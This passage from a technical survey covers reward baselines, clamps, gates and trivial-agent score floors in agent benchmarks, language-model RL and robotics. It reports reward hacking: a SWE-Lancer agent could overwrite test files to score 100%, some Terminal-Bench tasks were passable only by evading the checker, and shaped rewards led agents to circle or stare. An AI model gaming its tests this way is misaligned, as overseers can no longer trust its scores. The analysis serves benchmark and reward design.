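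Researchers can also use fixed rules to test the explanation of an experimental result. In one exploratory experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a limited number of requests and asked them to choose whether to retry or skip whenever the service failed. In one condition, failures became more frequent as the agent progressed, and the researchers cut the request allowance partway through. In the other, failures had the same average intensity but did not escalate, and the allowance was not cut.

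Three language models fetched a smaller share of the records in the escalating condition, with losses between 0.046 and 0.087. The smaller allowance was enough to explain the drop, since a rule that always retried lost 0.096, more than any of the models. The drop therefore need not reflect a weakness in how models handle growing pressure. Zhang and colleagues recommend running such rules before an experiment to check that the choice under study can affect the score.

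### Benchmarks that report the controls

Few benchmark builders publish results for trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and gave credit for this only to GAIA, a test for general assistants, which reports how well a search engine does. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' checklist to their own benchmark and five similar ones, and found such a baseline only in their own.

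MultiVerse tests agents on errands across simulated versions of services such as email, calendars and payment systems. The do-nothing agent, which gives one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools, passed 0 of 397 tasks. That count has no sampling error for these tasks, because both they and the agent are fixed. For new tasks built the same way, a standard approximation puts the pass rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

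Yang and colleagues didn't test which parts of the design produce the zero, but two features probably explain most of it. The reference solution changes the database in 389 of the 396 tasks used in the main experiments, so an untouched database is almost always wrong. An attempt must also pass every check that applies to it. Code inspects the final database, and language models compare the agent's changes with the reference's, check any required answer and check that the agent followed its instructions. If a question calls for no change, the agent still has to give the right answer.

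Even if an agent that does nothing scores zero, an agent may still be able to succeed without the relevant information. One group of MultiVerse tasks requires a detail that only the user knows, such as which of ten playlists to use, so we can see how agents perform when that detail is missing. Out of 18,000 attempts at these tasks, 5,311 ended without any reply from the user, and 248 of those passed.

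Yang and colleagues reviewed all 248. In 169, the agent picked a default from the options it could see, and that default happened to match the stored answer. In all 45 successful attempts at the playlist task, the agent chose the same title, the one that sounded most like the requested style of music. All 45 would have failed if the stored answer had been any other playlist. If a designer varies the stored answer at random between two options, an agent that always picks the same default will succeed at most half the time on average.

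Terminal-Bench's developers run empty solutions and the task authors' reference solutions as controls for the bottom and top of the benchmark's scale. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 28,801 runs from a snapshot of the third version's development of this benchmark of command-line tasks, including 1,309 runs of empty solutions and 1,605 of reference solutions. The paper does not report how many of the empty solutions passed.

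The ceiling needs measuring because tasks that no agent passes, which would usually be considered hard, may be unsolvable. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The author's own solution also failed on 14 of these, and another 21 lacked enough evidence that anyone could solve them. Of the 125, 78 passed all the checks, but only 25 of those had more than one recorded run of the reference solution, so for most of them the ceiling is based on a single run.

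Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend that, for every task no agent solves, benchmark builders report a reference solution that passes and an empty one that fails. They add that the empty solution's failure rules out only the simplest leak. Four of the 125 tasks could be passed only by getting around the checker, which an empty submission would not reveal. Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any job. The Terminal-Bench record includes 4,668 runs in which the builders looked for such exploits by telling an agent to pass by any means available.

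### Driving without looking at the road

Self-driving researchers ran into the same problem with agents that could see only part of their situation. In the early 2020s, they often compared planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by measuring how far a planned path lay from the one the human driver took over the next few seconds. This is called open-loop evaluation because the planner's choices don't affect the recording.

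*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li et al., 2024) showed that a small network could compete with leading planners without using any camera images. Its inputs were the car's own motion, such as its speed and heading, and a simple driving command. About three quarters of the recordings show a car going straight, so extending the current motion usually gives a path close to the human driver's. The network's output still depended on the state, since its inputs included the car's speed, but it had no information about the road or other cars, which a planner most needs to see.

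NAVSIM, a driving benchmark from the same year, excluded test scenes in which a trivial agent that kept its current velocity already scored well. It also excluded scenes in which the human driver's own path scored badly, to check that good driving could earn a high score. NAVSIM scored a short simulation of the planned path on criteria such as collisions, staying on the road and progress, instead of measuring distance from the human's path.

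On the remaining scenes, the constant-velocity car scored a little over 20 points out of 100 and the human about 95. A network that received only the car's own motion and the driving command still scored about 66, so filtering against one trivial agent did not prevent a slightly better-informed one from scoring well. A designer who wants to know whether a planner uses its cameras should therefore take 66 as the baseline. A planner that scores 84 has closed about 62% of the gap between that baseline and the human score.

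The packing line needs a similar test if cartons arrive on a fixed schedule. An agent that sees only a clock could then pick up every carton on time and match the reference perfectly, yet fail as soon as one came late. Removing the observations one group at a time, with the clock last, would show whether the clock alone is enough to match the reference.

### When doing nothing is right

Doing nothing is sometimes correct, so a pass by a do-nothing agent is not always an error. An airline's agent should refuse some refunds, and a robot with no carton in front of it should wait. If a designer removed all such cases, an agent that granted every refund would score higher than it should, and training on the remaining tasks could teach it to act when it shouldn't.

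On τ-bench, an agent can pass a refusal task without knowing that it should refuse. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the task, because they hold that an agent should be able to pass if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. A designer can keep the refusal tasks and report them separately.

Suppose an airline test has 100 tasks, of which 38 require no change to the database. One agent passes all 38 and 12 of the other 62. A second agent passes 19 of the 38 and 31 of the 62. Both score 50%, and both have a normalised score of 0.19 if the do-nothing agent's score of 38% is treated as zero. An airline would want separate results for the two groups of tasks, because the first agent passes 100% of the tasks that require no change and 19% of the rest, while the second passes 50% of each.

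The separate figures also keep readers from assuming that an agent scoring below the floor has learned nothing. The GPT-4o agent's 35% normalises to −0.05, but the agent may have completed many bookings correctly and lost marks by granting refunds that it should have refused.

The checker can also require evidence from the agent, such as looking up the ticket before refusing or giving the right reason in its reply. MultiVerse includes both kinds of check, as some examine the record of the agent's actions and others compare its final answer with a reference. Searching for a keyword would be a weak check, since an agent that outputs everything it has will include the keyword.

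Designers can also write tasks in pairs. Each customer with a non-refundable ticket is matched with one who makes the same request but has a refundable ticket, and the agent scores only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always refunds then scores zero. The floor is still above zero, because an agent that tosses a coin for each customer gets both right a quarter of the time. This is another case in which a random mixture beats every constant action, so testing only the constant actions would put the floor too low.

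For the packing robot, the simplest way to split the score is to report agreement separately for states where the reference waits and states where it does something else. The robot that always waits scores 100% and 0%. The robot from the earlier example that agreed in only 60% of states scores 43% and 100%, so it handles every carton correctly but often moves when it should stand still.

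## Subtracting a baseline and clamping at zero

A designer who knows the average reward a robot receives by always waiting can subtract that amount from the reward at each step. On the packing line, waiting agrees with the reference in 70% of states, so a match then scores 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 and a miss scores 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. A robot that always waits averages zero per step, and a perfect imitator averages 0.30.

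If all episodes have the same length, subtracting a constant from the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. In an episode of 1,000 steps, subtracting the baseline lowers the waiting robot's total from 700 to 0 and the imitator's from 1,000 to 300, so the imitator is still 300 points ahead. If the agent can prolong or end an episode, the sign of the reward matters too. To change what the agent learns in episodes of fixed length, the designer also has to clamp the result, or subtract an amount that varies with the state or the action.

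### The baseline inside the training algorithm

Many training algorithms already subtract a baseline of their own, for a different purpose. Policy-gradient methods make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ is the baseline, often an estimate of the average return from that state. The baseline drops out of the expected gradient because it doesn't depend on the action, so it only multiplies $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is zero, as in the proof for on-policy distillation.

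Subtracting a baseline reduces noise. If two actions lead to returns of 100 and 101, training without a baseline strongly reinforces whichever action the agent samples, and the difference between them shows only over many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, a single sample of either action moves the policy in the right direction.

A reward baseline can change the agent's goal because it changes the reward. If the designer subtracts a different amount in each state, the agent can gain by moving to states where the amount is small. The algorithm's own baseline does not create this incentive, because it is used only in the update for the current step and does not change the returns of earlier steps.

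### What to subtract

The candidates differ in how much unearned reward they remove. The table compares four of them on the packing line, without a clamp.

| Baseline | Amount subtracted | Always waits | Perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Best constant action | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Score for waiting in the current state | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| An earlier version of the robot that agrees 80% of the time | 0.80 on average | −0.10 | 0.20 |

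Uniform chance is the easiest baseline to calculate, since the designer only needs to count the actions. It is too low whenever the reference favours one action. With this baseline, the waiting robot earns 60% of the perfect imitator's reward.

The score for waiting in the current state averages 0.70 on the line, the same as the constant baseline. Subtracting it also leaves a robot in the parking bay with no reward, because the robot is only waiting there. However, this method requires a reference that can provide an action in any state. A robot can also still exploit the carton that is too heavy to lift. By staying beside it and copying the reference's attempts, the robot earns 1 per step, more than three times what a perfect imitator averages on the line.

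### Where to apply the clamp

Designers often replace negative results with zero, so that an agent never loses reward for a poor attempt. Suppose the designer of the packing robot subtracts 0.70 and clamps at every step. A match still scores 0.30, but a miss now scores 0 instead of −0.70. This is the original reward multiplied by 0.3, so the waiting robot still averages 70% of the maximum (0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21).

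Subtracting the baseline works only because losses on some steps cancel gains on others, and clamping at every step removes the losses. The designer can instead average the agreement over several steps, subtract 0.70 and then clamp, so that gains and losses cancel before the clamp is applied. In a window of 10 steps, the waiting robot then earns a reward only if the reference waits at least 8 times. If the states are independent from step to step, this happens in 38% of windows, and the average reward over all windows is about 0.056.

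| Where the designer clamps | Always waits | Perfect imitator | Waiting as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| At every step | 0.21 | 0.30 | 70% |
| On a 10-step average | 0.056 | 0.30 | 19% |
| On a 100-step average | 0.018 | 0.30 | 6% |

Whether a clamp works therefore depends on where the designer applies it. Only luck remains in the last two rows, and it shrinks with the square root of the window's length. With a long window, however, the robot receives feedback less often and has to learn which of its 100 actions earned the reward.

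The window figures also depend on how the waiting is spread out. If the reference waits for 70 steps and then works for 30, most 10-step windows contain only waiting or only work. The waiting robot matches the reference fully in seven windows out of ten and not at all in the rest, so it earns 0.21 again. To avoid this, a window needs to cover at least one whole cycle of the line.

A designer can also subtract more than the floor, which removes most of the reward earned by luck. With a baseline of 0.80 on a 100-step average, the waiting robot earns about 0.0002 and the perfect imitator still earns 0.20. But a robot that has improved from 0.70 to 0.78 earns almost nothing for the improvement.

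More generally, a clamp removes the ranking between better and worse attempts that fall below the limit. A robot that chooses actions at random agrees with the reference policy in 25% of states. The robot from earlier sections that handles every carton but often moves when it should wait agrees in 60%. With a baseline of 0.70 and the clamp applied to a 100-step average, the random robot gets practically no reward and the other gets about 0.0003. Training therefore has almost no signal for improving from the first behavior to the second, and a robot that always waits gets about 60 times as much reward as the one that handles every carton.

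The clamp also rewards variance. Suppose one robot agrees with the reference in 75% of steps in every window, while another alternates between windows of 100% and 40%. The steady robot has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70. If we subtract a baseline of 0.70 and clamp at zero, however, the steady robot earns 0.05 per window and the erratic one averages 0.15, because the clamp raises the scores of its bad windows from -0.30 to zero.

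### Subtracting what a model knows without reasoning

RLPR, the method that rewards a language model for the probability it gives to a stored answer, combines a subtraction with a clamp. A question may have an answer so obvious that the model would give it a high probability after any reasoning, or none. Yu and colleagues therefore compute a second score, $r'$, by asking for the probability of the stored answer with the reasoning left out. The reward is

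$$\hat r = \text{clip}(0, 1, r - r')$$

where the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the stored answer has an average token probability of 0.5 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reasoning earns 0.3.

The method needs no program to check answers. Yu and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The model's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 when they trained it with a rule-based checker. They also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on two benchmarks of scientific and mathematical questions.

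| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtracting $r'$ and clipping | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without the filter on reward spread | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Product of token probabilities instead of their mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The filter drops questions on which the model's attempts all earn similar rewards. These questions are usually too easy or too hard for the model to learn much from. The cutoff for reward spread changes during training with a running average of that spread.

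It is harder to say why subtracting $r'$ helps, because the training algorithm should cancel it. By default, Yu and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each question, eight in their case, and compares them with one another. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces a response:

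$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. The score without reasoning is the same for every response to a question. Subtracting it from each reward lowers the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation alone:

$$\frac{(r_i - r') - (\mu - r')}{\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) states the general rule that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group does not change the advantage. Even without group normalisation, $r'$ would drop out of the expected gradient, because it depends only on the question.

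So $r'$ can affect training only through the clip. For example, four responses might have rewards from 0.2 to 0.8, with a score without reasoning of 0.5.

| $r$ | Advantage, with or without subtracting $r'$ | Reward after the clip | Advantage after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.3 | +1.63 |

After the clip, training no longer distinguishes between the two responses whose reasoning made the answer less likely. It also stops reinforcing the third, whose reasoning did help, and concentrates on the best. The standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.12, so the filter may drop the question if it uses the clipped rewards. The clip would have no effect with $r'$ at 0.1, but with $r'$ at 0.9 all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

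This suggests that the step Yu and colleagues call debiasing works by choosing which questions and responses to learn from. Their test removed the subtraction and the clip together, so it doesn't show this directly. A useful further experiment would keep the subtraction and drop the clip, which under GRPO should give the same results as using $r$ alone, apart from random variation.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER, another reward based on a stored answer. NOVER ranks the responses to a question by how well each one predicts that answer, so subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the ranking. VeriFree rewards the probability of the whole stored answer, and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that it produces no learning if that probability starts almost at zero. A reward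 can therefore be flat for weak attempts even without a clamp.

### The group's own average as a baseline

Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, reward correct solutions to mathematics problems for similarity to an expert's solution. They compare two solutions by the changes that training on each would make to the model. For each solution, they compute a vector from the gradient at the model's output layer, then take the cosine between the model's vector and the expert's. They then subtract the average cosine of all the model's correct attempts at the problem, including the one they are scoring. They clamp the result at zero, multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Wrong answers get no bonus.

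The clamp is meant to protect correct solutions that don't resemble the expert's by ensuring that they never earn less than 1. Group normalisation can undo that protection. On six training problems that the model solved by different methods, correct solutions had an average cosine of 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they didn't. Suppose four attempts at a problem are all correct and two use the expert's method. With these cosines, the average is 0.29 and the rewards are 1.08, 1.08, 1 and 1. Normalising the rewards gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the two correct solutions that use other methods less likely.

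The similarity bonus does not seem to have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate on a single attempt from 8.0% to 9.2%, and its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 33.8% to 36.5%. But the bonus was useful only in addition to the reward for correct answers. When Zheng and colleagues removed that reward, the model did much worse than one trained on correctness alone.

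### Clamping at chance

Robotics and game-playing offer a version in which a second network supplies the score and the designer subtracts the score of a random guess. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that collect information for a network called a discriminator. In one task, the agent receives a number from 0 to 127 and walks for 20 steps through four rooms. The discriminator sees where the agent ends up and guesses the number. The agent's reward is

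$$r = \max\big(q(y \mid \tau) - p(y),\, 0\big)$$

where $q(y \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right number $y$ after the walk $\tau$, and $p(y)$ is the chance of guessing it blindly, here 1/128. A high reward means that the agent has learned a different destination for each number, and each destination counts as a skill.

The two networks learn together, so early rewards are noisy. Earlier methods used the logarithm of $q$, which magnifies errors when $q$ is small. An error of 0.01 in either direction changes the logarithm by about 0.02 if the true value is 0.5. If the true value is 0.02, overestimating by 0.01 adds 0.41 and underestimating by 0.01 subtracts 0.69. The logarithm therefore also lowers the reward on average, and using $q$ itself avoids both problems.

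The clamp rests on the idea that a good discriminator should rarely do worse than chance after observing the agent, so a score below chance probably means the discriminator has had too little training. Adding the clamp to the linear reward produced about 23 more skills, in an environment where at most 103 are possible. With the logarithmic reward, it added only about 1.5. In a second task, where a robot circled a table to count partly hidden objects, the clamp made almost no difference with the linear reward and lowered accuracy by about 3.5% with the logarithmic one.

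The gain of 23 skills is surprising because the clamp changes each reward by at most 1/128, or about 0.008. All numbers are equally likely and all walks are the same length, so subtracting 1/128 cannot change which policy is best. The benefit must come from turning slightly negative rewards into zero. This plausibly helps because the discriminator scores badly in places the agent has rarely visited, where even a small penalty discourages exploration. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

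In the counting task, Li and colleagues also show a robot that stayed still and guessed from its first view when the reward was 1 for a correct count and 0 otherwise. The clamped linear reward led the robot to look around before it stopped.

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known earlier use of the same formula, in the video game Minecraft. The paper trained a network called MineCLIP on videos and their transcripts to judge whether 16 frames of play match a written goal. For the goal "shear a sheep", MineCLIP compares the frames with that phrase and with alternatives such as "milk a cow". If $P$ is the probability that the goal is the best match among $N$ phrases, the reward is $\max(P - 1/N, 0)$. The paper compared this formula with using $P$ unchanged as the reward.

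| Task | Success with $\max(P - 1/N, 0)$ | Success with $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the first has a standard deviation of 37 points. The comparison again changes the subtraction and the clamp together. Fan and colleagues explain only the clamp, which is meant to ignore uncertain estimates that fall below a random guess. *RL-GPT* (2024) later used the same formula with 32 phrases, and *FOUNDER* (2025) used it for a comparison method.

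The baseline $1/N$ is uniform chance, and an agent can score above it with very little effort. For goals that involve static objects, such as finding a portal, Fan and colleagues found that agents trained on the raw probability could learn to stare at the object without approaching it. With 32 phrases the baseline is only 0.03, so a good view of the portal would still earn a high reward after the subtraction. The team switched to the change in probability from one step to the next, $P_t - P_{t-1}$, which gives no reward for continuing to stare. This worked well for static objects but badly for animals, reaching 7.6% on milking and 0% on hunting cows.

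### Skills that stand still

A score can be well above chance and still reward trivial behaviour. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found this in methods that train an agent to make its skills distinguishable. These methods maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits, which measures how well an observer can infer the skill from the states. A simulated four-legged robot trained with an established method of this type learned to hold various postures on the spot but never to walk.

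The postures correctly solved the problem as stated. Mutual information depends on whether an observer can tell two states apart, regardless of the distance between them. If each skill bends a leg at a slightly different angle, a discriminator can identify every skill perfectly from the angles. Walking to a different place for each skill would earn no more reward and would be much harder to learn. Subtracting the score of a random guess doesn't help, because the robot's score is well above that baseline.

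Park and colleagues changed what the reward measures. Their network $\phi$ turns each state into a point, and a skill $z$ is a direction in the space of those points. At each step, the robot earns

$$r_t = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^\top z$$

which is positive if it moves in the direction of the skill and negative if it moves back. They also require that $\phi$ never place two points further apart than the states themselves are. Without that rule, training could raise the reward by stretching the map while the robot stayed where it was.

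When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate points cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = \big(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\big)^\top z$$

The total reward depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so standing still and walking out and back both earn zero. The robot learned to travel long distances in many directions. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) discusses the method as a basis for later work.

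### An earlier checkpoint as the baseline

A model's own past can serve as a baseline too, which removes the reward for whatever the model had already learned by then. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, fine-tuned language models on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy, or checkpoint, halfway through. They then continued with reinforcement learning, and paid for each token

$$r = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

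where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fully fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{half}}$ the checkpoint.

The subtraction counters a bias towards short answers. A log-probability is never positive, so under the first term alone an extra token never raises the score. If tokens average −0.5, a 10-token answer scores −5 and a 100-token answer −50, so the model gains by stopping early. If the same tokens average −0.55 under the checkpoint, subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability changes the scores to +0.5 and +5. A small incentive to write longer answers replaces the length penalty. For text written by the fine-tuned model, the average reward at each token is that model's KL divergence from the checkpoint, which is never negative.

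In the experiments, training improved the model when the baseline was subtracted and made it worse otherwise. The figures below are win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, so 50% means no change.

| Model | With the checkpoint baseline | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 46.4% |
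| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 48.1% |

Checkpoints from around the halfway point of training worked best. With a much earlier checkpoint, the model is rewarded for almost everything it has learned, including the basics, and the rewards vary more. A late checkpoint is so similar to the model that little reward remains.

This baseline depends on the action, so it does not cancel out of the gradient, and it changes which tokens training makes more likely. A token with probability 0.9 under both models gets no reward. One that rose from 0.05 to 0.10 gets a reward of 0.69, and one that rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets 2.30, although it remains very unlikely. A model trained on this reward alone could therefore drift towards rare tokens whose probability happened to rise. The training software that Li and colleagues used includes a KL penalty,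 which works against this drift.

### Paying for progress

Paying for change, as the rewards for approaching a portal or travelling in a direction do, deprives an agent of income from standing still. It is safe only if the designer charges for retreats as well. Suppose the packing robot earns the distance by which its gripper gets closer to a carton, and a clamp replaces every retreat with zero:

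$$r_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\, 0)$$

A robot that starts one metre away and reaches straight for the carton earns 1 in total. A robot that repeatedly moves its gripper 10 centimetres forward and 10 centimetres back earns 0.1 on every second step. Its total exceeds the first robot's after 21 steps and keeps growing until the episode ends.

In the classic case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

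One remedy is to reward the agent only when it beats its best result so far in the episode. *MineDojo* uses a hand-written reward for approaching a cow, given only when the agent gets closer than ever before in the episode, and *RL-GPT* does the same for combat. Moving back and forth therefore can't raise the total above the starting distance. When the task is to hunt a cow, *MineDojo* resets the record after each hit, because the cow runs away and the agent has to chase it again. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) applies the idea to MineCLIP's score. It subtracts a fixed 21, smooths the result over 50 steps and rewards the agent only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. The smoothing also makes it harder to gain reward from one lucky frame.

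A more general remedy comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), who discussed the bicycle. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to the goal. On top of the task reward, the agent earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Added up over an episode with the usual discounting, everything cancels except the two ends:

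$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total extra reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. The extra reward can guide the agent during learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

The discount factor in the formula prevents an agent from getting more reward by moving back and forth than by standing still. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the potential is minus the distance in metres. An agent 10 metres away receives 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 for moving one metre forward, then −0.90 for moving back. The discounted total is 0.199, the same as for standing still for two steps. If the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the formula and rewards the plain change in distance, the same loop yields 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 while standing still yields nothing, so the agent gains slightly by circling.

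*Beyond Imitation* uses the same result to justify its reward. For a fine-tuned model, each log-probability equals an underlying reward for the token plus a difference of potentials, so using either as the reward favours the same policies. Restoring the potential terms should make no difference in theory, but it lowered win rates by about 2 to 9 points. Li and colleagues think this happened because the estimated potentials were noisy.

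Potential-based shaping cannot replace the task reward, because on its own it gives every policy the same total and leaves the agent nothing to learn. Park and colleagues could build their whole reward from differences in potential because they did not set the final potential to zero, so the agent was still rewarded for distance travelled. The shaping rewards also cancel only if the negative ones are kept. If a designer clamps $F$ at zero to avoid penalizing the agent, moving away from the goal again loses no reward, and the agent can accumulate reward by riding in circles.

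## Paying only at selected steps

A designer can also keep the similarity score unchanged but restrict when the agent receives it. A gate is a condition that determines which steps or attempts earn the reward. On the packing line, the designer could use a similarity threshold and reward the robot only when the gripper comes within five centimetres of its recorded position. Another gate gives the reward only where the reference does something unusual, such as anything other than waiting. The designer could also withhold the reward for lifting a carton until the robot has gripped it, so that each subgoal counts only after the earlier ones. The strictest gate gives a single reward at the end of the shift, if every carton is in its box.

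Some gates act on whole questions or attempts. RLPR's filter drops questions when all attempts at them earn similar rewards, some training programs ignore responses that exceed a length limit, and a simulator can end an episode once the robot strays too far from the recording.

### The floor under a gate

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each match at the 30% of steps where the reference moves or picks up, and nothing at the others. A robot that always waits now earns nothing. A robot that always moves left matches the reference at a third of the rewarded steps, so it earns a third of the maximum. A robot that never waits can earn the maximum if it chooses correctly whenever the reference acts, because swinging its arm about during the other 70% of the shift doesn't reduce its reward.

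The inverse-frequency weights from the earlier example, 0.36 for a matched wait and 2.5 for any other match, are a softer gate because they still reward matches at every step. The table shows each robot's reward as a share of a perfect imitator's.

| Reward | Always waits | Always moves left | Never waits, otherwise perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Paid only where the reference acts | 0% | 33% | 100% |
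| Inverse-frequency weights | 25% | 25% | 75% |

No choice of weights can bring the floor below 25% here. Exactly one of the four actions matches the reference at each step, so four robots that each repeat a different action together collect the whole reward, and the best of them must get at least a quarter. Under the hard gate, the waiting robot gets nothing, so the other three split the whole reward.

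The designer can also choose a weighting in between, with each weight proportional to $f^{-k}$, where $f$ is the action's frequency in the reference's log. Setting $k = 0$ gives plain agreement, and $k = 1$ gives inverse-frequency weighting. At $k = 0.5$ the floor is 47%. When $k$ is above 1, the rare actions become the easy ones to exploit, and the floor rises towards the hard gate's 33%.

These figures assume the usual mix of states. The hard gate gives no reward in the parking bay, where the reference would always wait, so the robot has no reason to hide there. But the carton that is too heavy to lift becomes more attractive, because a robot beside it can still get a reward of 1 per step, while a perfect imitator's average reward on the line falls from 1 to 0.30.

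A similarity threshold can do even worse. The driver passes an obstacle one metre to the left or right, equally often. If the agent must come within half a metre of the driver's path, always passing on the left earns half the maximum reward and driving straight at the obstacle earns nothing. But if the tolerance is widened to one metre, driving straight at the obstacle earns the maximum in every state.

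A gate changes the score that trivial agents get, so the designer has to run them again on the gated reward. The gate also leaves the agent's behaviour untrained at steps that earn no reward.

Inverse-frequency weights avoid the second problem but magnify noise. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) gives an example in which only a rare action earns a reward, and the goal is to estimate from a log how well an agent would do by always taking it. If the action has a probability of 0.01, each occurrence gets a weight of 100, so in a log of 1,000 steps the estimate is the number of occurrences divided by 10. The correct value is 1, but the estimate is typically off by about 0.31. The packing-line weights are milder, since a matched pick-up counts seven times as much as a matched wait.

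Weights can also depend on the agent's own choices. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Fast Image Retargeting* (2020) trained an agent to resize images by choosing among several operations. The agent tended to settle on a few of them because relatively strong operations won more often in self-play. To counter this, the method adjusted each operation's weight in the training loss according to how often the agent had chosen it in wins and in losses.

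### Cutting idle steps from the recording

Researchers who train robots by direct imitation often delete the steps where the demonstrator does nothing, which builds a gate into the data. *CrafterDojo* (2025) did this for Crafter, a simple survival game. Half of the recorded actions were "do nothing", and nearly half of those came while the character slept. The filter removed all idle actions during sleep and any other idle run shorter than 20 steps. It kept longer runs because waiting can be a tactic, as when the character stands beside a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows. Idle actions fell to about 3% of the data, and the game score rose from 95.5 to 97.7.

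The effect was much larger on a real robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several imitation methods on recordings that began with the operator staying still, typically for 2.8 seconds. With one method, Diffusion Policy, the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the idle openings, which made up 17% of the frames, it failed to start in 15 of 150. The arm probably got stuck because staying still kept it in the same state in which the recordings showed it staying still.

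A filter can also remove useful steps. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes robots that get stuck making tiny, repetitive movements near positions that demand precision. Filtering small actions out of the data and letting the robot carry out more of its planned actions between observations avoided the pauses but could hurt performance. This may be because precise work often consists of small movements.

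Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, show how robots can act in situations that their training never covered. They tested six trained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In a simulated kitchen, they gave each policy an empty instruction. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes.

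The training data contained no example of a robot being asked to hold still. Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines also delete idle steps. The experiment does not separate these two causes, so deleting idle steps may account for only part of the result.

Telling the robot "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six policies from moving. Jang and colleagues retrained one policy after replacing 15% of its training instructions with empty or meaningless ones, for which the correct response was to hold still. The retrained policy no longer completed tasks when given such instructions, but it reliably kept the arm still in only one of three training runs. It also still moved when the instruction described something impossible, a case the retraining had not covered.

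### Paying for subgoals in order

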